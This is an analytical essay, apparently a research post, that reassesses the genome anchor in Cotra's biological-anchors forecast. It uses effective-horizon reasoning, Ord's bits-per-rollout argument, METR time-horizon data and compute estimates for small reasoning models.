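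Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years and OpenAI's Dota system needed 7,000. Stochastic gradient descent applies the same kind of update to every piece of data, whereas a person can reason about what new evidence implies. Gradient descent had not become much more data-efficient over decades of use, so she thought researchers were unlikely to write a learning algorithm by hand that matched people.

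In her view, a transformative model would need to match them. It would have to learn many different jobs as it went along, or do research in fields that moved too fast for humans to teach it. Training would therefore have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning.

Natural selection gave humans their ability to learn. Dogs can learn to guide the blind over several months, and circus animals learn routines over weeks or months. Cotra takes this as evidence that selection improved the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes about that long to tell which of two similar models learns better, then the effective horizon, H, is also months or years.

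She called this a "naive" default. The length of a generation shows how long natural selection took to evaluate an organism, but a trainer may be able to design a quicker test. In her example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person, she set the horizon at one hour. A trainer could give the model a new game every hour and reward it for its final score. The case for a horizon of years is stronger for abilities that only show their value over years, such as building expertise in a scientific field.

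Cotra also described what long-horizon training might look like. Copies of a model could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years, or a model could spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person would then judge the result. Developers now train reasoning models on mathematics much as in her theorem example, except that each attempt lasts an hour or two at reading speed.

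### Composing short steps

Cotra listed several ways researchers might avoid long horizons, and one closely resembles a reasoning trace. People often make long-term decisions by reasoning in words. In her example, someone sells a company because the offer is good. The offer is good because the company isn't worth much more, since it would need many more users and the owner has no idea how to find them. Each step is short, so a model could learn it from quick feedback.

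Researchers could train a model on short reasoning steps, then have it chain many of them together or arrange them in a large search tree. They could then train the model to give the conclusion directly. The improved model would build better chains, and the cycle could repeat. AlphaZero learned this way, by training its network to predict the move its search would choose. This turned a decision that seemed to need a long horizon into a series of short-horizon problems.

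Current training matches the first half of this proposal, since models learn short steps by predicting text and then string thousands of them together in a trace. It only partly matches the second half. In distillation, the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's whole chain, so it still has to write one for every new problem. In Cotra's version, the model would learn to reach the conclusion without writing the chain, which would also save runtime compute.

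Distillation shortens the effective horizon because the teacher's trace supplies the correct next token at every point, so a 30,000-token trace gives the student about 30,000 pieces of feedback instead of one. But some model had to acquire the skill first, as DeepSeek's R1 did through reinforcement learning. Distillation spreads that training over many small models without removing the need for it, so a distilled model's short horizon understates the training it took to discover the skill.

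There is some evidence that models can do more than expected without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), researchers estimated that without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks of a length somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour for a person, probably 15 to 40 minutes. From data up to April 2026, the same group had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. The Astra estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

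One would expect this if models were absorbing the results of longer chains, but other causes are possible. Epoch AI notes that reasoning within a single forward pass has been improving exponentially, but doesn't think reinforcement learning is driving the trend. It suggests that the improvement may depend on larger models. If so, a model with about a billion parameters may have to keep writing out its reasoning.

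### Do short skills carry over to long tasks?

The horizon would also stay short if skills learned on short tasks worked on long ones. For example, Cotra argued that a large enough model trained on addition problems with more and more digits would probably become able to add numbers far longer than any it had seen, because learning the rules of addition is the most natural way to do well at every length. She also noted that people can plan for outcomes more than a generation away, although evolution never selected directly for that ability.

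Good short-term skills sometimes make long-term ones less necessary. A typical game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes. Its fast combat was so strong that it could beat people despite its own mediocre strategy. This helps only when short-term skill can compensate for poor planning, whereas in the arithmetic example the model learns the longer task.

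Small reasoning models partly transfer what they learn on short tasks to longer ones. Nanbeige4.2-3B solved nearly half of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro although its reinforcement learning ended with short, easy tasks. However, it often failed by repeating itself or not stopping, and these failures matter most in long tasks. VibeThinker-1.5B wrote traces of up to 40,000 tokens after training with at most 32,000, but that increase is too small to show much.

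Cotra thought that fully exploiting these possibilities would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how. She considered it more plausible that researchers could reduce H to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### One reward per rollout

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model gets a reward only if the final answer of a complete attempt, or rollout, is right. A mistake at token 2,000 and a clever idea at token 20,000 affect the same reward, so the trainer can't measure whether a small change to the model helped until the rollout is finished. A 30,000-token rollout is therefore one data point with an effective horizon, H, of 30,000 tokens.

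Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) measures in bits how much a model can learn from its training data. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from one token of text. Common tokens are easier to guess, so the average falls to about 11 bits for a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. The preceding text makes each token easier still to predict, and Ord estimates that a token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

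He checked this figure against the size of GPT-4. He assumes the model has about 1e12 parameters, which can store about 3e13 bits, and was trained on 1e13 tokens of text. That is 3 bits of storage per token.

A reward for success or failure supplies at most one bit per rollout. If p is the model's chance of success, the information in the reward is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9 and about 0.08 when p is 0.99. The formula helps explain why VibeThinker's developers gave the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. Their measure D is the one-bit maximum minus this quantity, in different units, so the weight falls as the reward becomes less informative.

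DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the May 2025 version. Ord calculates that reinforcement learning supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token when rollouts exceed 10,000 tokens. The 30,000-token trace in the worked example supplies at most 1 bit, while pretraining text of the same length supplies roughly 90,000 bits.

The gap is wider for long tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read. Ord guesses that about a million of these were output. If a developer trained a model on such tasks with one reward each, the model would receive less than one bit per million tokens it wrote. At 5 tokens per second, H would be 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, for tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. That is well into Cotra's medium range.

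Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn from each token, and that it may learn much less from either kind of training. The bits also differ in value, since it is almost always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

He thinks the low information rate mainly affects breadth. Reinforcement learning took DeepMind's game-playing programs far beyond human level, but training on one Atari game usually made learning another harder. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen. The VibeThinker models' weak science scores fit this pattern, but they also fit their developers' explanation that small models have too little room for facts.

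### Does the inefficiency get worse with scale?

In *How well does RL scale* (2025), Ord extended the argument to total training compute. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times more runtime compute gives about the same improvement as 100 times more training compute. From OpenAI's charts, he had inferred that reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as runtime compute for the same improvement. Matching 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, would therefore take about a million times more reinforcement learning. He attributes this to how little information each reward contains.

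Ord's argument has a gap, because low information per FLOP doesn't by itself explain why reinforcement learning scales worse than pretraining. If reinforcement learning always supplied a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, it would need ten thousand times more compute to reach any given level, but each further tenfold increase in compute would bring the same gain as in pretraining. For that gain to be smaller, the information per FLOP has to fall as training proceeds. That could happen if developers move to longer rollouts as their models improve. Ord expects rollouts to lengthen as systems work more independently, so this is a plausible way to complete his argument, though the charts he used don't test it.

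Epoch AI also doubts the thin data behind Ord's estimate and points out that better methods can change the result considerably. In one study of smaller training runs, a method called Scaled RL improved scores more than twice as fast as GRPO, a common alternative, as compute increased on comparable tests. OpenAI also had little reason to economise when it trained o1 and o3, because reinforcement learning was then a small part of the total cost. Since then, developers have probably built better and more varied training tasks.

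These improvements affect how many rollouts a model needs but don't necessarily shorten H. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from letting models use longer outputs productively. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the academic version of his argument, Ord predicts that most future gains from this kind of training will require many more reasoning tokens. If models need longer traces to improve, and trainers reward only the result, H will grow.

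### Rewarding the steps

A trainer can shorten H by giving feedback before the end. If a checker could reliably score whether each tenth of a 30,000-token trace had helped, H would fall to 3,000 tokens, or ten minutes. Cotra expected human judges to play this role. Parents reward children for brushing their teeth long before the benefit shows, and a person who understands which actions usually lead to good outcomes could reward a model in the same way. She also suggested that a model that predicts such judgements might need far fewer parameters than the model it trains, in which case a small amount of human feedback would support a lot of training.

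Giving partial credit at the end helps less here. Ord notes that a graded reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits instead of one, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Even with four useful bits, the 30,000-token trace would provide less than a twenty-thousandth of the information in ordinary text of the same length. H would still be the full trace, because the model would learn its grade only after finishing.

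Some developers already reward individual steps, as Nanbeige's lab did in agentic tasks, where it is often easy to tell whether an action such as running a command worked. In a proof, however, a step can look sensible and still lead nowhere. If a checker counted such steps as progress, the model would learn to write convincing steps, and the trainer would need to see the final result to notice the problem.

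### Averaging a mixture of horizons

Developers train reasoning models on both ordinary text and whole rollouts, so the model's H has to be some kind of average. Cotra illustrated one with an imaginary robot that has to control many moving parts. It gets a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to move at all is hard but takes short experiences. Learning to go left takes very long experiences but is so simple that a few may be enough. With N data points of the short kind and M of the long kind, the effective horizon might be

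(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

For a reasoning model, a short data point is one next-token prediction and a long one is a 30,000-token trace. If 99% of the data points are of the short kind and 1% are traces, the average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 30,000 ≈ 301 tokens

At 5 tokens per second, this is about one minute. If every data point is a whole trace, the average is 30,000 tokens, or 100 minutes. (At 3 tokens per second, the two averages are about 100 seconds and 2 hours 47 minutes.)

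A trace for an AIME problem lasts 12 minutes if we measure it by the time a human would take on the task, so the mixture averages about 7 seconds. Total compute is no lower, because F is higher when measured this way.

A mixture with 1% traces is much more extreme than it sounds, because the traces contain 99.7% of the tokens.

| Data points that are whole traces | Tokens that are in traces | Average H in tokens | Average H in reading-speed time |
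|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 million | 1% | 1.01 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 in 30,000 | 50% | 2 | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 99.7% | 301 | 1 minute |
| 1 in 10 | 99.97% | 3,001 | 10 minutes |
| All | 100% | 30,000 | 100 minutes |

For 1% of Nanbeige4.2-3B's data points to be 30,000-token traces, its developers would have needed about 280 billion rollouts, with roughly 300 times as many tokens as the 28 trillion in its pretraining text. Even if a developer used as many tokens for rollouts as for pretraining, the average H would be only 2 tokens. By this method, today's small models have horizons of well under a second.

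But this average describes the data developers chose, which may not be the mixture that a transformative model needs. The formula gives the same weight to a token of ordinary text as to a rollout that teaches a rare, valuable skill. Cotra was unsure whether one can divide a model's capacity among skills this way.

Cotra had heard three views about the right mixture of training data. The first is that the model learns nearly everything it needs from predicting text and requires very little further training, which would keep H near the top of the table. The second is that a substantial share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must be long experiences, especially ones that teach the model to learn complex new skills. If those experiences last a year, even a 1% share gives an average H of more than three days. Cotra first leaned towards this second view and later became very uncertain.

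The third view lies between them. It assigns a fraction q of the data to the shortest experiences, the same fraction of what remains to the next shortest, and so on, to represent skills that transfer only partly from shorter tasks to longer ones. Cotra used ten lengths, each ten times the last, from one second to a billion seconds, and assigned whatever data is left to the longest. The average length is 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and 15 minutes when q is 0.8.

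Even at 0.8, the longest experiences, which last 32 years, account for more than half of the 15-minute average, though they are only about one data point in two million. At 0.2, they are 13% of the data and account for 97% of the average.

The choice of q matters much less if a long reasoning trace is the longest experience the model needs. With five lengths, from one second to 10,000 seconds (the time to read 50,000 tokens), a q of 0.2 gives an effective horizon of about 70 minutes and a q of 0.8 gives 28 seconds. These differ by a factor of 150, while Cotra's results differ by a factor of about 150,000. Most of her uncertainty therefore comes from whether a transformative model has to learn anything that takes years to show its value. Success on mathematics contests provides little evidence about that, because a program can check the answer as soon as the model gives it.

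### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon, from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model should succeed half the time. It is easy to confuse with H, but it describes what the finished model can do, while H describes how long a trainer must wait for useful feedback. A chess student whose coach comments on every move learns with a short H, but can still win a four-hour game.

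METR timed people on a set of software and research tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and estimated how the models' success rate falls as tasks take people longer. By its measurements, GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 (2025) 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with this task set, and acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the set contains relatively few tasks that the newest models fail.

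Estimates of how fast horizons are growing vary. METR originally found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction two months later lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Other 2026 estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

In a footnote, Cotra observed that GPT-3's successes were mostly on tasks that take a person less than a minute, and thought this was consistent with a short effective horizon (H). By the same reasoning, success on 16-hour tasks might suggest that H has risen to hours, but a model can become able to do longer tasks without any change in the length of its training experiences.

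Suppose a task consists of many short steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If its accuracy rises to 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Its horizon doubles even though only its reliability on short steps has improved. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. Learning to recover from mistakes may require longer training rollouts, so this explanation is compatible with either a short or a long H. Developers could show which is right by publishing the lengths of their rollouts, but Ord notes that they usually don't.

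The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different increases in task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a steady relationship between human time and difficulty for models. He found that difficulty barely rises for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may reflect this flat stretch more than any ability to sustain work over longer periods.

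Growth may also slow because of training. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. Such a slowdown would fit Ord's view that this kind of training takes a lot of compute to scale. It wouldn't show whether longer rollouts were the cause, since gains from any method would slow once its budget stopped growing quickly.

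METR's November 2026 update bears more directly on H. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models on work relevant to AI research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

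Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. We would expect the weak results on judgement if H is long, but also if the difficulty is that nobody can say precisely what counts as success. Slow feedback can't fully explain the weak results in philosophy, where an argument takes only minutes to read and score.

Benchmarks may also overstate models' performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's figures suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks selecting tasks that a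 computer can grade, which also give the quickest feedback in training.

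## What happens to the genome anchor's training estimate?

Putting the small model from the worked example into Cotra's formula cuts the genome anchor's training estimate from 1.3e33 FLOP to about 3e28. Shortening the horizon from five years to one competition problem cuts it again, to about 1.3e23. That is close to the compute developers use to pretrain a model of that size, but the match is a coincidence. Small reasoning models use far less compute than a brain and learn mostly by predicting the next token, so they are weak evidence about the genome anchor, which assumes few parameters, brain-like compute and years of experience.

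### The estimate in three steps

The formula multiplies F (the FLOP per subjective second), H (the effective horizon length) and the number of data points. The table keeps the number of data points at 7.5e8, one per parameter, and changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | F | H in subjective seconds | Training FLOP | Cost at 1e17 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1e16 | 1.7e8 (5 years) | 1.3e33 | $13 quadrillion |
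| Small model's compute | 2.3e11 | 1.7e8 (5 years) | 3e28 | $300 billion |
| Small model's compute and one AIME problem | 2.3e11 | 720 (12 minutes) | 1.3e23 | $1.3 million |

The original inputs assume that the model needs ten times the brain's compute, that a trainer must wait about five years to see whether a change helped, and that one such experience per parameter is enough. The last assumption is the easiest to challenge. Under Cotra's own rule for ordinary networks, a model this size needs 28 data points per parameter, which would raise all three totals 28-fold. She also warned that a genome-like design might need more data than her rule predicts, and nobody can check this without such a model.

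The next line replaces the brain-like F with the worked model's 2.3e11, which is the compute it uses on an AIME problem divided by the seconds a contestant gets for one. Basing F on reading speed instead would reduce both F and the total to about an eighth of these values. The substitution assumes that a transformative model needs no more compute per second than a model solving high-school competition problems. A critic would object that F came from the brain because the brain is the only known system with the relevant abilities, and that we can't infer the compute those abilities need from one narrow skill.

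The five-year horizon is also a problem when F is this low. At the worked model's 42 tokens a second, five years of experience is about 7 billion tokens, but Alibaba designed the model for a context of 32,000 tokens. The 3e28 figure is therefore based on five years split into about 236,000 separate problems, with nothing carried over from one to the next. A trainer would learn little more from such a run than from a single problem. If the model instead kept all 7 billion tokens in one context, attention alone would take about 4.3e24 FLOP per experience, bringing the training total to about 3e33, roughly two and a half times the original estimate.

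The third line sets H to 12 minutes. F × H is then the compute of one 30,000-token trace, 1.7e14 FLOP, so how one measures subjective time no longer matters. A model with exactly 7.5e8 parameters would use perhaps 1e14 FLOP for the same trace, which would bring the total to about 8e22.

This assumes that the result of one short problem reflects everything a transformative model has to learn, which contradicts the genome anchor's definition. The rollouts also provide too little information. With right-or-wrong rewards, 7.5e8 rollouts supply at most 7.5e8 bits, one eighth of what the genome holds.

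Cotra also doubted totals this low because she thought that, if they were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. She therefore gave no probability to anything under 1e23 FLOP, roughly what DeepMind used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and gradually restored the probability between 1e23 and 1e27. Under that rule, a total of 1.3e23 keeps only about 3% of the probability it would otherwise have had. Her reasoning has held up so far, since developers have trained many models with about this much compute and none is transformative.

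### What small reasoning models cost to pretrain

At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, pretraining a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes

6 × 1.5e9 × 1.8e13 ≈ 1.6e23 FLOP.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the size of the pretraining dataset as 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation, but individual models may have trained on more or fewer tokens than that. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba trained the previous generation's half-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models on a higher-quality set of 7 trillion, partly to limit the cost of training the larger ones. The 1.6e23 figure could therefore be off by a factor of about two.

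VibeThinker-1.5B starts from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5. According to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025), Alibaba made this version by training the general model further on more than 1 trillion tokens of mathematics. This further training adds about 6% to the compute.

Qwen3, the next generation, used about twice as much text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of more than 30 trillion tokens for every model in the family, a second stage of about 5 trillion with more mathematics, code and synthetic data, and a short final stage on long documents. *MobileLLM-R1* puts the total at 36 trillion. That paper's own 950-million-parameter model was trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, drawn repeatedly from about 2 trillion tokens of carefully chosen public data.

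| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 19 trillion | 13,000 | 1.7e23 |
| AgentMath-1.7B, built on Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7e23 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 4.2 trillion | 4,400 | 2.4e22 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3e23 |

These figures leave out attention, which adds little because developers pretrain on short sequences. Alibaba used 4,096 tokens for most of Qwen3's pretraining, and at that length attention would add about 12% for a model like the worked example.

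Post-training takes even less compute than pretraining. Xu and colleagues report 3,900 H800 hours for VibeThinker-1.5B. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so at full speed those hours come to 1.4e22 FLOP, less than a tenth of what pretraining took. The real figure is lower because chips spend much of a rollout waiting for memory.

The third line of the earlier table, 1.3e23, is within a factor of three of the figures for most of these models, but this is a coincidence. The recomputation uses 7.5e8 data points of 30,000 tokens each, or 22.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's dataset had 18 trillion. The first total is the number of bytes in the human genome multiplied by the length of a long mathematics trace, while the second is the amount of good text Alibaba had collected by 2024. With more typical traces of 11,000 tokens, the recomputed figure falls to 3e22. With 28 data points per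 parameter, it rises to 4e24. The formula also counts only the compute for running the model, not for correcting its parameters, so a fair comparison with pretraining would at least triple the recomputed figure.

The two kinds of training also differ in how much feedback the model gets. Pretraining has a horizon of one token, so 18 trillion tokens give the model 18 trillion corrections. The recomputed training run gives it 750 million, or 24,000 times fewer.

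The formula does not predict these models' pretraining compute from a one-token horizon. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Cotra's rule gives about 3.7e10 data points, or 25 tokens per parameter, and Alibaba used about 480 times as many. So the small models' abilities come from few parameters and a great deal of data per parameter, whereas the genome anchor saves compute by needing little data.

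### Teachers, screening and rollouts

The pretraining figure counts the small model's own compute but leaves out the compute used by other models, which is mostly inference. Generating a token takes a third as many FLOP per active parameter as training on it once, so a teacher with more than three times the student's active parameters uses more compute to generate the text than the student uses to train on it once.

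AgentMath-1.7B is documented well enough for a rough estimate of its training compute. Luo and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve 392,000 problems and kept the 346,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek-V3 then added code to the solutions, processing each one in 3,000-token pieces. After discarding failures and adding some examples of corrected mistakes, the developers had 316,000 solutions averaging 16,900 tokens, and they trained the student model on the full set six times. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters but activate about 37 billion for each token.

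For the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the developers selected hard problems by having their own 8-billion-parameter model attempt every candidate eight times and dropping those it always solved, which left 42,000. At each training step, the student made eight attempts at each of 64 problems. The developers don't give the number of steps for the smallest model, so the estimate below uses 400, the length of a comparison run with the 8-billion-parameter model. It also uses 27,000 tokens per attempt, the middle of the range for that model.

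| Stage | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 3.6e13 | 3.7e23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 writes solutions | 6.6e9 | 4.9e20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 reads and rewrites them | 1.2e10 | 8.7e20 |
| Student learns from them, six times | 3.2e10 | 3.3e20 |
| 8-billion-parameter model screens problems | at least 8e9 | at least 1.3e20 |
| Student's rollouts | 5.5e9 | 1.9e19 |
| Student learns from its rollouts | 5.5e9 | 5.6e19 |

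Everything after pretraining adds up to about 1.9e21 FLOP. The teachers account for roughly 70% of it and the student's own rollouts for 1%. Screening the problems took at least six times as much compute as the rollouts because a larger model did it. These figures count only the parameter terms. Including attention would increase the compute for the stages with long traces by half or more, with the largest increase for the DeepSeek models. Post-training would still be around 1% of total training compute or less, so the inference performed during this model's training is small enough to ignore.

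Some omitted uses of compute may be much larger. Part of the pretraining text also came from other models. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists "extensive use" of mathematical data written by the previous generation, Qwen2-Math, among the new generation's main features. The largest Qwen2-Math model had 72 billion parameters. If it had written the whole trillion-token corpus, that would have taken 1.4e23 FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's true share is surely lower, since only part of the corpus was synthetic and models of several sizes trained on it.

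Other developers rely on model-written text even more heavily. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for one family of models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1e23 FLOP to generate 8 trillion tokens. If small models keep learning from synthetic text, a growing part of the compute behind them will be inference that their developers don't count as training.

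Xu and colleagues estimate that post-training the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, took 147,000 H800 hours, or up to 5e23 FLOP at full speed, not counting its pretraining. Whether to include this compute in the student's total depends on the question. A company that wants an inexpensive mathematics model can leave out R1's training compute, because R1 already exists and thousands of other projects use it. The genome anchor is meant to estimate how much compute it would take to produce an ability that no model has yet, so there would be no teacher to copy.

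The $7,800 that VibeThinker-1.5B's developers report covers the two training stages but not failed experiments. Xu and colleagues mention many academic teams that fine-tuned the same base model and scored below 20% on the 2024 AIME, including one well-known method that reached 6.87%. A full account of what it took to find a working recipe would include those attempts. But Cotra also leaves out experiments. She estimates the compute of a final training run after researchers have had two to five years to design it, so the omission doesn't bias the comparison with her figure.

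### Can a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes be enough?

The case for the genome anchor starts from VibeThinker-1.5B's strong performance with twice the anchor's 7.5e8 parameters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra said she allowed about three orders of magnitude on either side of that figure. The resulting range, from under a million to 750 billion parameters, also includes DeepSeek-R1, so a model's falling within it isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis.

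The genome anchor differs from the others in its ratio of compute to parameters. It requires about 1.3e7 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, while the worked model uses about 150. Cotra also had in mind a design that trains on few data points per parameter. The small reasoning models meet neither condition. They are ordinary networks that their developers run many times, and they trained on between 4,000 and 60,000 tokens per parameter.

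A defender of the anchor can reply that running a network many times is a crude way of getting many operations out of few parameters. A genome does something similar when every cell follows the same instructions, and long traces have shown that this reuse helps more than researchers in 2020 had reason to expect. The reply is stronger for a much longer trace. Suppose the worked model wrote one unbroken trace for five years, at 42 tokens a second, and remembered all of it. It would average about 2.5e16 FLOP per subjective second, and its KV cache would end up holding about 1e14 numbers, which is roughly the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain. On paper, the model would then have brain-like compute and brain-sized memory with only 1.5 billion parameters.

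Nobody has built anything like it, and there is no evidence that a small model could use a record that long. Even at about 3,200 tokens a second, the maximum that Erdil's formula gives for a model of the genome's size, one five-year experience would take 26 days, and training would need hundreds of millions of such experiences.

The more basic difference is that a brain keeps what it learns. The genome specifies a brain that goes on to learn, and most of what an adult knows is stored in connections that the genome does not specify. A looped network builds only a temporary trace. At 30,000 tokens, the worked model's cache holds about 4e8 numbers, roughly 200,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses, and the model discards them when it answers. It starts the next problem with the same parameters, so looping gives a small model more operations but no lasting place to store what it learns.

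The evidence modestly suggests that small parameter counts limit reasoning less than people assumed, but it is almost no evidence that researchers could train a genome-like design. Cotra's scepticism about training one still looks right.

### Can a small core of long experience be enough?

On Cotra's preferred reading, the model is an ordinary large network that learns mostly from short experiences, and the genome only limits how many long ones it needs. Small reasoning models fit this description. AgentMath-1.7B's training had about one rollout for every 176 million tokens of pretraining text, if the estimate of 205,000 rollouts is right. In *Enhancing Math Reasoning in Small-sized LLMs via Preview Difficulty-Aware Intervention*, Di and JoyJiaoW (2025) further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had reinforcement learning, using 40,000 problems with 16 attempts at each.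 Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 43.1% to 50.0%, or about two more problems out of 30. One pass through that data is 640,000 rollouts, less than a thousandth of the 7.5e8 long experiences the genome would allow.

If a transformative model needed as few long experiences as AgentMath-1.7B did, and each still lasted five years at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the long part of its training would take about 3.5e29 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less than the original estimate. This is the largest reduction that results from these models could support under this reading, and it depends on two assumptions that are probably false.

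The first is that the rollouts taught the model its skill. At one bit each, 205,000 rewards carry at most 25 kilobytes, compared with the genome's 750 megabytes. Rewards that small can steer a model towards abilities it already has, but they can't supply many new ones. Luo and colleagues' results for their 8-billion-parameter model fit this. Increasing the number of teacher-written solutions from 2,000 to 300,000 raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 21.1% to 72.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.7%. Most of the long-horizon learning had therefore happened earlier, when DeepSeek trained R1, so a count of the student's rollouts doesn't include it.

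The other assumption is that five-year experiences would be as easy to learn from as 12-minute ones. The models' results don't test this, because even a rollout of 96,000 tokens, the highest limit that Luo and colleagues set in reinforcement learning, lasts only a little over five hours at reading speed.

Cotra wanted a model that learns new skills as efficiently as a person does, and competition problems also measure something close to the opposite. AgentMath's student read 5.3 billion tokens of worked solutions, which would take a person 34 years without sleep, after pretraining on text that would take about 230,000 years. It then solved problems of a kind it had seen many times. The training set that Di and JoyJiaoW used includes the AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, while a human student who sits the exam has perhaps worked through a few thousand problems. High scores after that much practice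 show that a small network can store a skill, but not how quickly it could learn a new one.

### Should cheap meta-learning have appeared by now?

Cotra had the same objection to both readings. If the genome determined how much compute learning to learn takes, then training a model to master new video games as quickly as people do would take 2.7e23 FLOP, and someone would already have done it. As of July 2020, nobody had.

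That observation is now dated for the largest models. They finish software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and it is hard to do that without learning something new along the way. But they took far more than 2.7e23 FLOP to train, so they don't support the idea that learning to learn takes little compute. The models in the pretraining table are the relevant test of that idea, and they strengthen Cotra's point in one respect. Alibaba used about half of her 2.7e23 FLOP to train Qwen3-0.6B and more than the full amount to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Several organisations have now trained models of about the size she named with the compute she named, and none of them has reported a small model that learns unfamiliar skills at a human rate.

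All that compute went into predicting text, though, with a horizon of one token. Her hypothetical run consists of 7.5e8 separate hours, in each of which a model has to learn something new and gets a score at the end. As far as the published record shows, nobody has tried that at any size. Developers now lack the tasks rather than the compute. At 5 tokens a second, an hour is 18,000 tokens, so the whole run would involve about 13.5 trillion, fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. But AgentMath's reinforcement learning used 42,000 problems, and Di and JoyJiaoW used 40,000. A run on her scale would need nearly 20,000 times as many, each with something new to learn.

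Cotra made her argument on the condition that training data was not the bottleneck. Today it probably is, so the fact that nobody has done meta-learning with little compute is weaker evidence against the genome anchor than it was in 2020. A shortage of data is a plausible explanation, however much information it takes to specify a fast learner. Neither the small reasoning models nor the missing experiment gives much reason to move the genome anchor's 1.3e33 in either direction.

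## How do compute-based forecasts treat the cost of running models?

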